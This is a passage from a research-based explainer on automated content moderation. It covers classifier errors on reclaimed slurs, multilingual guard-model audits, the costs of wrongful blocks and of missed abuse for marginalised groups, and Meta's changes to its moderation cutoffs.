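Annotators often disagreed. Chance and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected from random labelling. On whether a slur was reclaimed, alpha was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.10 for the f-word and −0.03 for the n-word. Agreement on whether a post was derogatory was somewhat higher, between 0.19 and 0.33, but researchers usually look for about 0.8.

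Annotators disagreed partly because they saw only the text, without its context. Two of them read a tweet about women wanting "a lemonade moment" differently because only one recognized a reference to Beyoncé. Personal history also played a part. One trans interviewee did not reclaim the f-slur because they saw it as a word that cisgender gay men had reclaimed. Hiring annotators from the affected group is still worthwhile, but a provider that treats their majority vote as the truth will hide this disagreement.

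Chance and colleagues picked posts that another classifier had rated either highly toxic or not toxic, so the posts leave out the cases in between and are not a random sample of how people use these words. Their annotators all came from AI networks, and the researchers don't claim that these annotators represent their communities.

Even so, the annotators' answers differed from Perspective's scores. For each post, Chance and colleagues compared Perspective's score for identity attacks with the share of annotators who wanted the post reported. For the n-word, the average gap was 0.42 when annotators assumed the author was Black and 0.14 when they assumed the author wasn't. Perspective gave every post containing the word at least 0.40, in effect scoring Black users' posts as if outsiders had used the slur.

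The gap for the b-word was about 0.2 under either assumption, perhaps because so many people now use the word casually. The gap for the f-word was about 0.3 under both. One post used the f-word to mean a cigarette, as in British slang, and Perspective scored it 0.70 higher than the share of annotators who would have reported it.

Chance and colleagues oppose having platforms infer each speaker's identity, even if the right decision depends on who is speaking, because doing so would support surveillance. Inferring identity would also leave many cases unsettled, since their annotators disagreed even when they knew which identity to assume.

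### Do language models read reclaimed slurs better?

*Policy Over Purpose*, which Chance wrote with Kai-Wei Chang, tests eight language models on the same 300 posts. Four are moderation models: OpenAI's omni-moderation, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard. The others are general-purpose models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and a model trained on WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. It compares each model's verdict with the annotators' majority vote on whether the slur in each post was reclaimed or derogatory.

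The models' agreement with annotators was low. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three slurs. It was highest for the b-word. For the n-word, only Llama 3.1 scored above zero, at 0.04. Annotators had labeled about 59% of the posts reclaimed, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would be right about that often. Only GPT-4o and omni-moderation were right more often, and only with a prompt that defined the two uses.

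Model performance and annotators' agreement on reclaimed use both fell from the b-word to the f-word to the n-word. A model can't reliably match a majority label when annotators agree no more than chance would predict, so the poor results on the n-word don't show that the models understand Black users' language least. The models may well be biased against Black users too, but this comparison can't separate that bias from the difficulty of the labels.

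The disputed labels make little difference to WildGuard's result, because it flagged every reclaimed post as harmful and nearly every derogatory one. Its developers built it to check requests to chatbots rather than social media posts. But on this evidence, a forum that used it to moderate posts would block these slurs no matter who used them or why.

OpenAI's omni-moderation often gave posts that reclaimed slurs high scores for hate and harassment, while many derogatory posts with the b-word scored close to zero for hate. The audit also reports written explanations from this model, but OpenAI's public endpoint returns only scores and flags, so the explanations and the verdicts that came with them may reflect a different set-up than most deployers use.

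The general-purpose models were no better as a group than the moderation models, so the choice of individual system matters more than its type. Other tests also find large differences between systems. Fasching and Lelkes gave seven systems artificial sentences that combined a group with a hateful phrase, according to the Annenberg School for Communication. The systems were more consistent about race, gender and sexual orientation than about groups defined by education, interests or class. Mistral's moderation service was the most likely to classify a sentence as hate speech.

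*Policy Over Purpose* appeared in 2026 but covers models from 2024 or earlier. Omni-moderation is still in use, but GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 are far behind current models. Newer models can be much more accurate overall, as gpt-5.4-mini was in Hu's tests. Hu didn't report separate rates for reclaimed slurs or identity terms, so the improvement on those could be larger or smaller.

### An exception that works like a higher cutoff

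A deployer can write an exception for reclaimed slurs into the policy, but this may also lower the scores of derogatory posts. The audit's researchers tested such an exception with ShieldGemma, whose standard policy on hate speech bans racial slurs. Adding a statement that reclaimed language was not a violation lowered the average score of reclaimed posts by 0.13 and that of derogatory posts by 0.06.

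For the n-word, the two falls were nearly equal, at 0.15 and 0.13, which is much like raising the cutoff for posts with that word. If every score falls by 0.13 and the cutoff stays at 0.5, the system blocks only posts that previously scored at least 0.63. More reclaimed posts get through, but so do more attacks on Black people. For the b-word, the exception lowered the scores of derogatory posts slightly more than those of reclaimed ones.

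ShieldGemma still improved more than any other model on the audit's main measure, with its F1 score for recognizing reclaimed posts rising from 0.45 to 0.64. But it had been flagging too many reclaimed posts, and most posts in the audit were reclaimed, so almost any general reduction in its harm scores would have helped. On a forum where most uses of a slur are attacks, the same sentence in the policy could do more harm than good.

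Adding definitions affected other models differently. Gemma 2 changed more verdicts from wrong to right than from right to wrong for all three slurs, while Llama 3.1 and the WildChat model generally got worse. WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 had no prompt setting that the researchers could change this way. A deployer who writes an exception should therefore test it on derogatory posts as well as reclaimed ones, because a drop in complaints from wrongly blocked speakers doesn't measure how many more attacks are reaching their targets.

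## Are the same communities also less protected from abuse?

Some are, and raising the cutoff can leave them even less protected. If a classifier's only fault in one language is that its scores run high, raising the cutoff there reduces wrongful blocks while letting through little additional abuse. But if the classifier can't separate harmful messages from harmless ones, the same change exposes the community to more abuse.

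Most studies measure only one of the two errors. Those on over-blocking mostly cover varieties of English, while those on missed harm mostly cover languages with little training data. There are hints that some groups face both errors. In the 2024 audit of commercial services, for example, Microsoft's scores for messages about LGBTQIA+ people were no better than chance, so no cutoff could have kept both errors low.

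### A test in eleven languages

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, measured both errors in the same languages. They ran five openly available systems on HateCheck and its multilingual version, whose test sentences native speakers wrote or checked. For each language they used harmless sentences that look like hate, such as counter-speech quoting hate, statements negating it and swearing without malice. They also used about 140 sentences of implicit hate, which attack a group without slurs, profanity or open insults.

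The simplest system was a word list that flagged any message containing a listed word. Another was a toxicity classifier with a cutoff of 0.5. The other three were guard models: a small and a large version of Qwen3Guard, and PolyGuard, which was trained on all eleven languages. The table gives the share of harmless look-alikes that four of the systems flagged, followed by the share of implicit hate they missed.

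| Language | Word list | Toxicity classifier | Qwen3Guard (large) | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53% / 61% | 52% / 42% | 26% / 9% | 61% / 1% |
| Portuguese | 29% / 75% | 58% / 25% | 26% / 12% | 64% / 4% |
| French | 21% / 74% | 42% / 54% | 30% / 12% | 63% / 5% |
| Polish | 14% / 85% | 41% / 46% | 31% / 19% | 64% / 3% |
| Arabic | 4% / 100% | 44% / 52% | 29% / 63% | 69% / 16% |
| Hindi (in Latin letters) | 0% / 100% | 58% / 19% | 20% / 77% | 57% / 40% |

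An ordinary site would see much lower rates, because these sentences are all hard cases. Even so, the word list did badly in English, flagging 53% of the harmless sentences and only 39% of the hateful ones.

Native speakers distinguished hateful from harmless sentences much better than the systems did. Sabadin and colleagues compared each system's AUC, a measure of ranking quality, with the annotators' balanced accuracy, which averages their accuracy on hateful and harmless sentences. Guessing gives 50% on both. In English, the annotators reached 99% and the best system, PolyGuard, reached 87%. In Arabic, the annotators reached 86% and the best systems only 59%.

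In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system scored reliably lower than the annotators. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where annotators scored only 70% because they judged 55% of the sentences labelled harmless to be hateful. The French result probably reflects disputed labels more than good models. The annotators' score in English is unusually high because HateCheck kept only sentences whose label most annotators agreed with.

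The test has other limits. Developers built the three guard models to check requests to chatbots, not to moderate hate speech, and the sentences come from templates, not real posts. All three researchers have ties to Tuteliq, which develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour online. Sabadin and Harding founded the company, and Kingston advises it. They argue that systems should judge what a message does instead of which words it contains, an approach Tuteliq works on. They tested no Tuteliq product, and they published their code and every system's outputs, so others can check the figures. But the figures show only that existing systems do badly, and the researchers present the idea that a behavioural system would do better as an untested hypothesis.

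### One cutoff on differently calibrated scores

For the word list and the toxicity classifier, languages with fewer wrongful flags tended to have more misses. The rank correlation between the two errors was −0.91 for the word list and −0.73 for the classifier. A correlation of −1 would mean the two rankings of languages were exact opposites.

The word list's results depend on how much of each language it covers. It matched few of the Arabic sentences, so it flagged 4% of the harmless ones and missed all of the implicit hate. It flagged nothing in Hindi because its Hindi entries are in Devanagari script, while HateCheck's Hindi sentences are in Latin letters, like a lot of informal Hindi online. In other languages, the implicit hate it caught often contained identity words such as "gay" and "black", which also caused many of its wrongful flags.

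The classifier's errors differ by language because its scores are calibrated differently. Its typical score for a harmless look-alike was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, so a cutoff of 0.5 was lenient in French and strict in Portuguese. The classifier wrongly flagged fewer sentences in French than in Portuguese but missed more than twice as much implicit hate.

Separate cutoffs could even out the error rates between the two languages, but the classifier would still be poor in both. If a system flagged sentences at random, its false positive and false negative rates would add up to 100%. The classifier's add up to 96% in French and 82% in Portuguese.

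Where a classifier ranks messages well, setting a cutoff for each language may not take much data. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) tested this on news and sentiment datasets, setting aside texts the classifier was unsure about. It found that 100 to 200 labelled examples per language were enough, provided they resembled the texts the system would later handle. Reliability was 90% for Moroccan Arabic, Algerian Arabic and Nigerian Pidgin when the researchers shuffled the data before splitting it into one part for setting cutoffs and another for testing them. When they used the dataset's official parts instead, reliability fell to 80% for Moroccan Arabic and 85% for the other two.

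### Stronger models helped nine languages

The large Qwen3Guard ranked sentences much better than the small one in nine of the eleven languages, with an average AUC of 81% compared with 65%. In Arabic, the AUC rose only from 55% to 59%, and in romanised Hindi it stayed at 54%. PolyGuard had the same average AUC as the large Qwen3Guard in the nine languages, and the same AUCs in Arabic and Hindi.

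For Arabic speakers, moving from the small Qwen3Guard to the large one had much the same effect as raising the cutoff. The share of harmless sentences flagged fell from 43% to 29%, but the share of implicit hate missed rose from 50% to 63%. In English, wrongful flags fell from 41% to 26% and missed hate fell from 15% to 9%. An audit that counted only wrongful flags would have shown almost the same improvement in both languages.

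Romanised Hindi would look even better in such an audit. All three guard models flagged fewer harmless sentences in Hindi than in any other language, but they also missed the most hate there. The toxicity classifier missed only 19% of the Hindi hate, so it can be detected in Latin letters, although the classifier also flagged 58% of the harmless sentences.

No cutoff on PolyGuard's scores would serve Arabic speakers well. If the scores again form two equal bell curves, the AUC of 59% in Arabic implies that a cutoff chosen to make the two error rates equal would wrongly flag about 44% of the harmless sentences and miss about 44% of the hateful ones. In English, where the AUC is 87%, both rates would be about 21%.

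Other guard models also make more errors in some languages, but the type of error varies. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that its models over-blocked mainly in Indic and Southeast Asian languages and missed little harm. The multilingual model in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which checks chatbots' answers, missed 22% of harmful answers in Hindi and 5% in English. A higher cutoff might help Hindi speakers with one model and hurt them with another. The larger HaloGuard 1.0 model made more of both errors in Southeast Asian languages, and a new cutoff can't reduce both.

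*Explain the Flag* (2026) found that both Claude and Llama-based systems tended to over-flag Greek compared with English and French, so the problem isn't limited to Asian languages or Arabic.

### Counting "controversial" messages as unsafe

When Sabadin and colleagues counted only Qwen3Guard's "unsafe" label as a flag, the small model flagged 40 to 50% of the harmless look-alikes in ten languages and 23% in Hindi. Counting its middle label, "controversial", as well raised those rates to 78 to 85% in the ten languages and 68% in Hindi. A deployer who counted both labels to protect targets would block most counter-speech of this kind.

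The Qwen team calls its labels severity levels, but it built the "controversial" label from disagreements between models, so that label is partly a measure of doubt. A sentence that quotes hate to condemn it can easily cause such doubt, even if nobody would call it moderately severe.

Treating controversial messages as safe also lets more abuse through, and this affects targets in some languages more than in others. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives results for both modes on RTP-LX, a multilingual set of prompts. For the largest model, switching from strict to loose mode lowered the F1 score from 92.1 to 74.8 in English and from 88.4 to 43.5 in Arabic. Loose mode only removes flags, so the drops must come from missing more harmful prompts. A company that chose loose mode worldwide to avoid blocking counter-speech would give up far more protection in Arabic than in English.

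### How much of a gap is due to chance?

PolyGuard seems to be the clearest case of a model often making both errors in the same language. It flagged 69% of the harmless Arabic sentences, more than in any other language, and missed 16% of the implicit hate in Arabic, almost three times its rate in any other language except Hindi. Only the misses are clearly worse in Arabic than elsewhere, according to Sabadin and colleagues' statistics, although they present the result as a double failure.

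The difficulty is that the gap between the best- and worst-served groups is never zero in a finite sample. Suppose a system has a true error rate of 10% for each of ten groups, and an auditor tests 100 cases per group. Chance alone makes each measured rate vary, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points:

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 100) = 0.03

The highest and lowest of ten such results differ by about 3.1 standard deviations on average, so the auditor should expect a gap of 9.2 points even though the system treats every group equally. With 400 cases per group, the expected gap is still 4.6 points. Adding groups widens the expected gap because it creates more chances for an extreme result.

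The bootstrap, a common way to show uncertainty, resamples the data many times to get a range for the gap between the highest and lowest rates. It doesn't solve this problem, because that gap can't be negative. In the researchers' simulations, the range never included zero, even when the true gap was zero. They recommend instead shuffling the results among the languages thousands of times to see how large a gap appears by chance.

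By this test, PolyGuard's gap in wrongful flags was 12.3 points, while chance alone would produce about 12.6. Its gap in misses was 15.1 points even without Hindi, while chance would produce 8.4. This is good evidence that PolyGuard protects Arabic speakers less than most, but not that it wrongly flags them more. Arabic speakers still face both errors, because PolyGuard's rate of wrongful flags is high in every language.

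These chance gaps are large partly because sentences built from the same template tend to get the same verdict, and each language had only about 20 templates for implicit hate. Even with independent cases, an auditor needs about 200 per group for an 80% chance of detecting that one group's error rate is 20% when the others' is 10%. If that group's rate is 15%, the auditor needs about 800. The auditor needs that many harmless messages to measure wrongful blocks and the same number of harmful ones to measure misses, which is a lot to collect for a small community.

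### African and Southeast Asian languages

None of the eleven languages tested is among the least-resourced, so the test probably understates the problem for languages with fewer resources. In *AfriHate*, Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) note documented cases in the Global South of both absent moderation and censorship by keyword filters that ignore context. They also say that moderation has often focused on high-profile people while large hate campaigns against minorities went unnoticed.

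A single word can cause both errors. *Aboki* means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. A national word list that includes it will block friendly messages in the north, and one that leaves it out will miss insults in the south.

Muhammad and colleagues had native speakers label tweets in 15 African languages as hateful, abusive or neutral for the AfriHate project. The best model overall, which the researchers trained on all 15 languages, had an F1 score for hate of 88 in Swahili, 33 in Somali and 12 in Yorùbá. A score of 12 means the model missed nearly all the hateful tweets or was wrong nearly every time it labelled one hateful, but F1 doesn't show which. Some of the errors may have been hateful tweets that the model labelled abusive, which a site that acts on both labels would still catch. GPT-4o, with 20 examples in its prompt, scored 53 for hate in Yorùbá.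 The researchers say nobody should use models built on their data for automated removal, because the risk of false positives is high. They want native or near-native speakers to review the models' decisions.

Separate results for each kind of sentence are more informative. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve language models on Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, using templates that native speakers translated or corrected. In Tagalog, OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest overall F1 score, 82.6. It caught 88% of implicit hate but correctly labelled as harmless only 14% of the counter-speech that quoted hate. DeepSeek's model caught 38% of the implicit hate and correctly labelled 55% of that counter-speech.

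A system that guessed at random would get two shares that add up to about 100%. They add up to 102% for o3-mini and 93% for DeepSeek's model, so even o3-mini, the strongest model overall, was barely better than guessing on these two kinds of sentence. Tagalog speakers would be better protected with o3-mini, but it would silence most of those who quoted abuse to answer it. A small Qwen model got 68% on both kinds, though it caught much less open hate. These models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better.

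Protection also differs between groups that share a language. Ng and colleagues report F1 scores on a second set of test sentences, written by a language model, of 0.70 to 0.78 for hate based on religion or ethnicity, 0.55 for disability and 0.52 for people living with HIV. Further training on hate speech from social media raised the disability and HIV scores to 0.68 and 0.65, still below those for religion and ethnicity. A deployer that set a separate cutoff for each language would miss these differences unless it also measured errors by targeted group.

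## What do the two kinds of error do to the people affected?

People who are wrongly blocked lose posts, accounts, audiences and sometimes income. Missed abuse frightens people, gives them extra work and leads some of them to say less. Most of the evidence comes from surveys and interviews, which are better at showing what kinds of harm occur than how common they are.

### Whose posts do platforms remove?

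Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues, in *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (2021), asked 909 adults in the United States whether a social media site had taken down their content or account in the past year for reasons they disagreed with. Among transgender participants, 46% had lost content and 19% had lost an account, compared with 26% and 10% of cisgender participants. Among conservatives, 34% had lost content and 21% had lost an account, compared with 25% and 10% of political moderates. Black participants were not significantly more likely than white participants to lose content, but 16% had lost an account, compared with 10% of white participants.

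Even after the researchers accounted for age, income, education and other characteristics, transgender participants' odds of losing an account were about four times those of other participants, and Black participants' odds were 2.5 times those of white participants.

A second survey asked what the sites had removed, and the researchers analysed the answers of 207 people from the three groups. Fourteen of the 66 transgender participants had lost content that a site treated as adult although it seemed to follow the site's rules. One had posted a selfie with a taped chest, which Tumblr allowed, and another had posted videos of cats playing. Eleven of the 100 Black participants had lost posts about racism or racial justice. One post described atrocities against Black Americans and asked white people to confront their racist relatives. Fourteen of the 70 conservatives had lost posts that the researchers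 judged clearly false, often about COVID-19, and seven had lost posts containing hate speech.

Haimson and colleagues conclude that sites mostly removed conservatives' posts for breaking the rules, while many removals from transgender and Black users were mistakes or fell into gray areas. The evidence is suggestive but not strong, because the researchers relied on users' own descriptions of most posts. They disclose that they are all politically liberal and that none of them is Black. One gray-area example is "Men are trash", which a transgender participant posted about being sexually assaulted. A site could reasonably ban or allow that sentence, so whether removing it was a wrongful block depends on the site's rule.

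The survey also can't show how often classifiers make mistakes, because the researchers had no access to the platforms' logs and people who post more have more content that can be removed. In the second survey, about 23% of those who had lost content thought a volunteer moderator or administrator had removed it.

Platforms can measure removals directly, but they rarely publish the results by group. Haimson and colleagues cite a 2019 internal study in which Facebook's researchers found that proposed rules for automatically disabling Instagram accounts were 50% more likely to disable Black users' accounts than white users'. Managers halted the research, and the company later adopted similar rules without testing them for racial bias. The 50% figure compares how often the rules disabled accounts, not how often they did so wrongly.

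### What a wrongful block costs

The harm of losing a post depends on what the post was for. One transgender man came out on Facebook, and the post disappeared within an hour. He told Haimson and colleagues it reminded him that "trans people don't get a place on social media". Mayworm and colleagues argue that unequal treatment is itself a harm because it repeats the inequality people face elsewhere. On this view, the fiftieth wrongful block in a community can hurt more than the first, even if the posts are equally trivial.

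Some people also lose money. *Vulnerable, Victimized, and Objectified* (Heung, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 disabled social media creators and interviewed 20 of them. One had posted a video of herself trying on swimsuits, and TikTok removed it for breaking its guidelines, although she could find dozens of similar videos by women without her disability. She said losing views made it harder for disabled creators to earn a living. *Transgender and nonbinary social media users experience disproportionate content removals* (Hindi, 2024) also reports effects on livelihoods. Neither measures how much income people lost.

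A site can shrink a speaker's audience without removing anything. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) describes how this can happen through a recommender, the software that picks which videos each user sees. If hostile viewers react badly to videos by LGBTQ+ creators, the recommender may learn to show similar videos to fewer people, even though the videos break no rule. The creator receives no notice and has no removal decision to appeal.

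Many users change how they write to avoid removal, for example by using "algospeak", coded words and spellings meant to get past filters. Haimson and colleagues report that Black activists on Facebook have used slang, emojis and hashtags for this purpose, kept backup accounts, and built a system for telling one another who had been suspended and for which post. These tricks don't always work. One Black participant said Facebook objected to negative uses of the respelling "yt people" as well as of "white people". Kojah, Thach and colleagues (2026), in *The Burden of Bearing Witness*, describe such workarounds as extra, often invisible repair work for users.

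Others leave. One Black participant in the 2021 survey moved to a platform that felt safer. Some conservatives escaped wrongful blocking by going to Parler and Gettr, which promised looser moderation, but many lost interest because the sites filled with abuse and misinformation that moderation missed.

### What missed abuse costs

Of the 50 disabled creators in the 2024 survey, 48 had experienced hate or harassment because of their disability, and 39 had experienced sexual harassment. In one of the worst cases, a woman posted a 60-second video explaining why a word was offensive to people with her condition. Strangers threatened to kill her, sent threats to her mother and sister, and said they would send a bomb to an old address they had found.

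Disabled creators who were also LGBTQ seemed to face abuse more often. In a statistical model based on 48 of the creators, those who were LGBTQ had an 81% chance of facing ableist hate "often" or "always", compared with 34% for the others. With so few people, the true gap could be much smaller or larger.

The creators were not a random sample of disabled people, either. All had public accounts on which they had disclosed a disability, which probably exposed them to more abuse than most users face. But people who had already left social media because of abuse couldn't take part, so the study may miss some of the worst effects.

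Larger surveys show that severe online harassment is uneven among ordinary users too. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey of about 10,000 US adults, 51% of lesbian, gay and bisexual adults said they had experienced severe harassment, such as physical threats, stalking or sexual harassment, compared with 23% of straight adults. These are also self-reports, but the sample was meant to represent the country.

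Some of this abuse isn't a classifier miss. It arrives in private messages, which a site may not scan, or it breaks none of the site's rules. For example, one disabled creator reported a comment calling her a "cripple" and learned that it didn't violate the platform's guidelines. Lowering the cutoff wouldn't help her if moderators then applied the same guidelines and restored the comment.

When a platform leaves abuse up, the target has to deal with it. Heung and colleagues found that creators deleted comments by hand, asked friends to read replies for them, or turned comments off and accepted a smaller audience. The 19 YouTube creators interviewed by Zhong, Nair and colleagues found the platform's reporting feature of little use and relied mainly on tools for moderating their own channels.

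Abuse also makes people say less. Some of the disabled creators avoided contentious subjects such as cochlear implants. One refused to post a photo of herself in a wheelchair, and another stopped discussing her own condition and posted only about her service dog. A team that included Vashistha (2024) interviewed 20 disability advocates in India and similarly found that hate and patronising comments led them to censor themselves. Abuse can also cost people income. An autistic creator turned down valuable sponsorships because harassers cited her paid posts as proof that she was faking autism.

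People who only witness abuse may also post less. In *Ignorance is not Bliss* (2025), a later study of disabled users, Heung, Jiang and colleagues cite a Pew finding that 27% of Americans had decided not to post something after witnessing harassment. A platform that counts one loss per abusive message, as in the cost formula, leaves out these bystanders, as well as people who see a friend's harmless post removed and decide not to write a similar one. Nobody has good figures for how many posts either effect prevents, because unwritten posts leave no record.

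### When one error causes the other

In 2019, TikTok admitted that a leaked rulebook had told moderators to suppress videos by disabled people. The company had reasoned that these users were more vulnerable to bullying. The policy may have spared some of them abuse, but it also limited the audience of the people it was meant to protect. TikTok apologised and dropped the policy.

Abusers can also use false reports to get their targets blocked. In one case that Heung and colleagues describe, five people joined a disabled woman's livestream, called her slurs and mass-reported her as underage. TikTok accepted the claim, apparently because her dwarfism makes her look younger. She sent in her identification several times but couldn't livestream again for almost two years, until a relative contacted someone who worked there. Both kinds of error affected her, since TikTok missed the slurs and wrongly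 blocked her. Another creator was afraid to report hate in case the platform reduced the visibility of her own account.

Such cases make it hard to measure the two harms separately. If a woman stops streaming after an attack like this, a survey could count her as silenced by abuse or by moderation, depending on the wording of its questions.

Many people worry about both errors. *Build for Everyone* (2026), a report on AI by the LGBTQ advocacy organisation GLAAD, cites a 2025 survey by the group LGBT Tech in which 71% of LGBTQ adults in the United States were concerned about AI bias in content moderation, and 65% hoped that better moderation tools would protect LGBTQ users. If both figures come from the same respondents, at least 36% must hold both views. In its 2026 index of social media safety, GLAAD accuses platforms, including Meta and YouTube, of both suppressing LGBTQ+ content and failing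 to curb hate, according to The Advocate (2026). Scores fell on nearly every major platform in the index, but they don't measure how many people were harmed.

In a 2025 study, Heung and colleagues asked 23 disabled users how filters for ableist hate should work. Participants favoured warnings that let them decide whether to look. Most preferred choosing which types of hate to filter over setting an intensity level (the option closer to choosing a cutoff). Participants also feared that AI would hide harmless posts about disability, including posts with reclaimed words. Even an accurate personal filter changes only what its user sees, so everyone else can still see a false accusation about that user.

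None of these studies compares the size of the two harms in one population. Haimson and colleagues counted removals but not the abuse that the same people received. Heung and colleagues asked disabled creators about both in 2024, but they measured only how often hate occurred and learned about removals mainly from interviews. A platform therefore can't use this research to tell whether a community would accept the invented example's trade-off of 3.75 more abusive messages to avoid one wrongful block.

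A better study would survey the same people about how often each error happened to them and which trade-offs they would accept, then check their answers against the platform's logs. It would also need to include people who have left the platform, because a survey of current users misses anyone whom either kind of error drove away.

### A therapy client can suffer from both errors

In most of the cases so far, a looser cutoff helps speakers and exposes targets to more harm. But when someone talks to a chatbot about their mental health, both kinds of error hurt the same person. They lose support if a filter stops the conversation when they mention suicide, and they are also the one hurt if it lets through a cruel or dangerous reply.

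In *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether filters would interrupt legitimate therapy. They used 258 transcripts of counselling between people, 154 of which earlier researchers had rated as high quality and 104 as low quality. Two of the team labelled the transcripts for harms in OpenAI's categories, such as harassment, self-harm and violence. The team then ran OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma on each conversation five times and took the majority verdict. They also trained a small Mistral model to recognise harmful replies from counsellors.

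The results include each system's balanced accuracy and the share of harmful cases it caught. The false-positive rates in this table are calculated from those two numbers.

| System | Harmful cases missed | Acceptable cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI endpoint | 91% | 3% |
| ShieldGemma | 97% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66% | 33% |
| Mistral, trained for the task | 49% | 35% |

OpenAI's and Google's systems would rarely have interrupted a session, but they missed nearly all the harm. Llama Guard would have interrupted far more often, mostly because one of its categories treats specialised medical, legal or financial advice as unsafe. It flagged 28% of cases, and about 90% of those flags fell into that category, so a therapy service that switched the category off would see flags on only about 3% of cases.

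The Mistral model caught the most harm, but it also flagged more than a third of the acceptable cases. A service that used it to end conversations automatically would cut off many clients for no good reason. It would be more useful for choosing which conversations a clinician should review.

These figures are rough because, judging from the reported percentages, the test contained only about 35 harmful cases, so changing a few verdicts would noticeably change the miss rates. Most transcripts had only one annotator, and the paper describes the harmful cases sometimes as unsafe conversations and sometimes as toxic replies by therapists. Kim, Wang and colleagues tested OpenAI's separate moderation endpoint, not ChatGPT, whose training also affects how it answers someone in distress. They used the endpoint's yes-or-no flags, so a lower cutoff on its scores might have caught more harmful cases.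 They measured only the filters' verdicts, so the results don't show what happened to any client.

### Losses that nobody sees

Developers also filter text before they train a language model on it. A wrongful block at that stage removes a web page from the training data, and the page's author never finds out. Such removals may later cause the model to handle some people's language poorly or give little information about their lives.

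In 2021, Jesse Dodge and others studied this effect in C4, a collection of web text that Google built to train language models. Google had discarded every page that contained a word on a blocklist of obscene and offensive terms. The researchers estimated each page's dialect with Blodgett's model, which the studies of tweets also used. The blocklist had removed 42% of the pages classed as African American English and about 6% of those classed as the English typical of white Americans. It was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation, including some that were neither offensive nor sexual. Blodgett's model learned from tweets and may misjudge longer texts, but the gap is very large.

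In 2021, Albert Xu and others applied several methods for making language models less toxic and found that the models got worse at predicting new text, especially African American English and text that mentioned minority groups. Johannes Welbl and others at DeepMind found a similar loss that year when they reduced toxicity as measured by Perspective. After the strongest treatments, human readers often disagreed with the high toxicity scores that Perspective still gave to some of the models' output.

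These experiments used very old models, and developers now have better filters than a list of words. But leaving hateful text in the training data can also hurt people. GLAAD cites a 2024 UNESCO study in which Meta's Llama 2 produced negative content about gay people in about 70% of instances, and OpenAI's GPT-2 did so in about 60%. The figures don't measure how much of this came from the training data, and both models are also out of date.

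GLAAD argues that outsiders can't tell whether newer models have the same problems, because companies disclose too little about their training data and how they reduce bias. It adds that developers increasingly train models on text generated by other models, which could pass old gaps on to new systems. Dodge and the other researchers could measure what the blocklist had removed because C4 came from public web pages and they could rebuild it without the list. With a private dataset, only the developer can do this.

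## What happened when Meta moved its cutoffs?

Between 2020 and 2025, Meta (called Facebook until 2021) made at least four major changes to how readily its software hides or removes posts, some of which protected targets while others spared speakers. Meta rarely announces its cutoffs, so most of what outsiders know comes from leaked documents, an outside review and the Oversight Board, a body Meta created to review its moderation decisions. None of these sources gives error rates by group, so estimates of the effects on speakers and targets are partly guesswork.

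### 2020: insults to white people and men

For years, Facebook's software treated "White people are stupid" the same way as an antisemitic slur. In 2020 the company began ranking attacks by how harmful people thought the attacks were, according to internal documents obtained by the *Washington Post* and described in *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments* (Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly, 2020). Under the new ranking, "Gay people are disgusting" had a higher priority for automatic deletion than "Men are pigs".

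In the first phase, the software stopped automatically deleting contemptuous comments about white people, men and Americans. These comments still broke Facebook's rules, and users could still report them. The change worked like setting the cutoff for such comments above the highest possible score.

Facebook's own research prompted the change. Dwoskin, Tiku and Timberg reported that in 2019 the company asked more than 10,000 users to rate 75 examples of hate speech. Of the ten that users rated worst, five attacked Black people and two attacked LGBTQ people. But according to an internal document from April 2020, about 90% of the hate speech Facebook took down expressed contempt or disgust for white people and men or called them inferior. The period this figure covers is unclear.

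One cause was that mild insults are common, so the software found many of them. Another was that Facebook didn't let the software delete many slurs automatically, because the software couldn't reliably tell when members of a group were using them among themselves. This protected some Black users from wrongful blocks, but it also left up attacks on Black people.

The researchers proposed going much further, with software that would automatically delete hate speech only when it attacked Black, Jewish, LGBTQ, Muslim or multiracial people, but would still delete direct threats against anyone. Executives rejected the plan in February 2020, partly because it left out groups such as women and Mexicans. A document prepared for Joel Kaplan, the head of public policy, also warned of objections from "conservative partners". A Facebook spokesman said the full plan would have meant fewer automatic removals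 of contempt for multiracial people, which is hard to reconcile with the *Post*'s list of protected groups.

The approved change led to about 10,000 fewer deletions a day. It probably helped people who criticise white people or men, including Black users describing racism, whose posts the software had often removed. White people and men lost some protection. This first phase did not by itself catch more attacks on Black users.

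Nobody outside the company knows how many of the 10,000 comments were harmless. Facebook didn't publish the accuracy of its hate speech software, and Dwoskin and colleagues report that the company didn't collect data on whether some groups lost more content than others. Facebook also told its civil rights auditors that it had no data on which groups hate speech targeted, although its researchers had studied this.

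### A review of Arabic and Hebrew moderation

In May 2021, protests over planned evictions of Palestinians in East Jerusalem turned into wider violence, and Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were removing their posts. Meta commissioned a review from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR). BSR interviewed staff and affected people and analysed moderation cases in Arabic and Hebrew, including decisions by software and by human reviewers.

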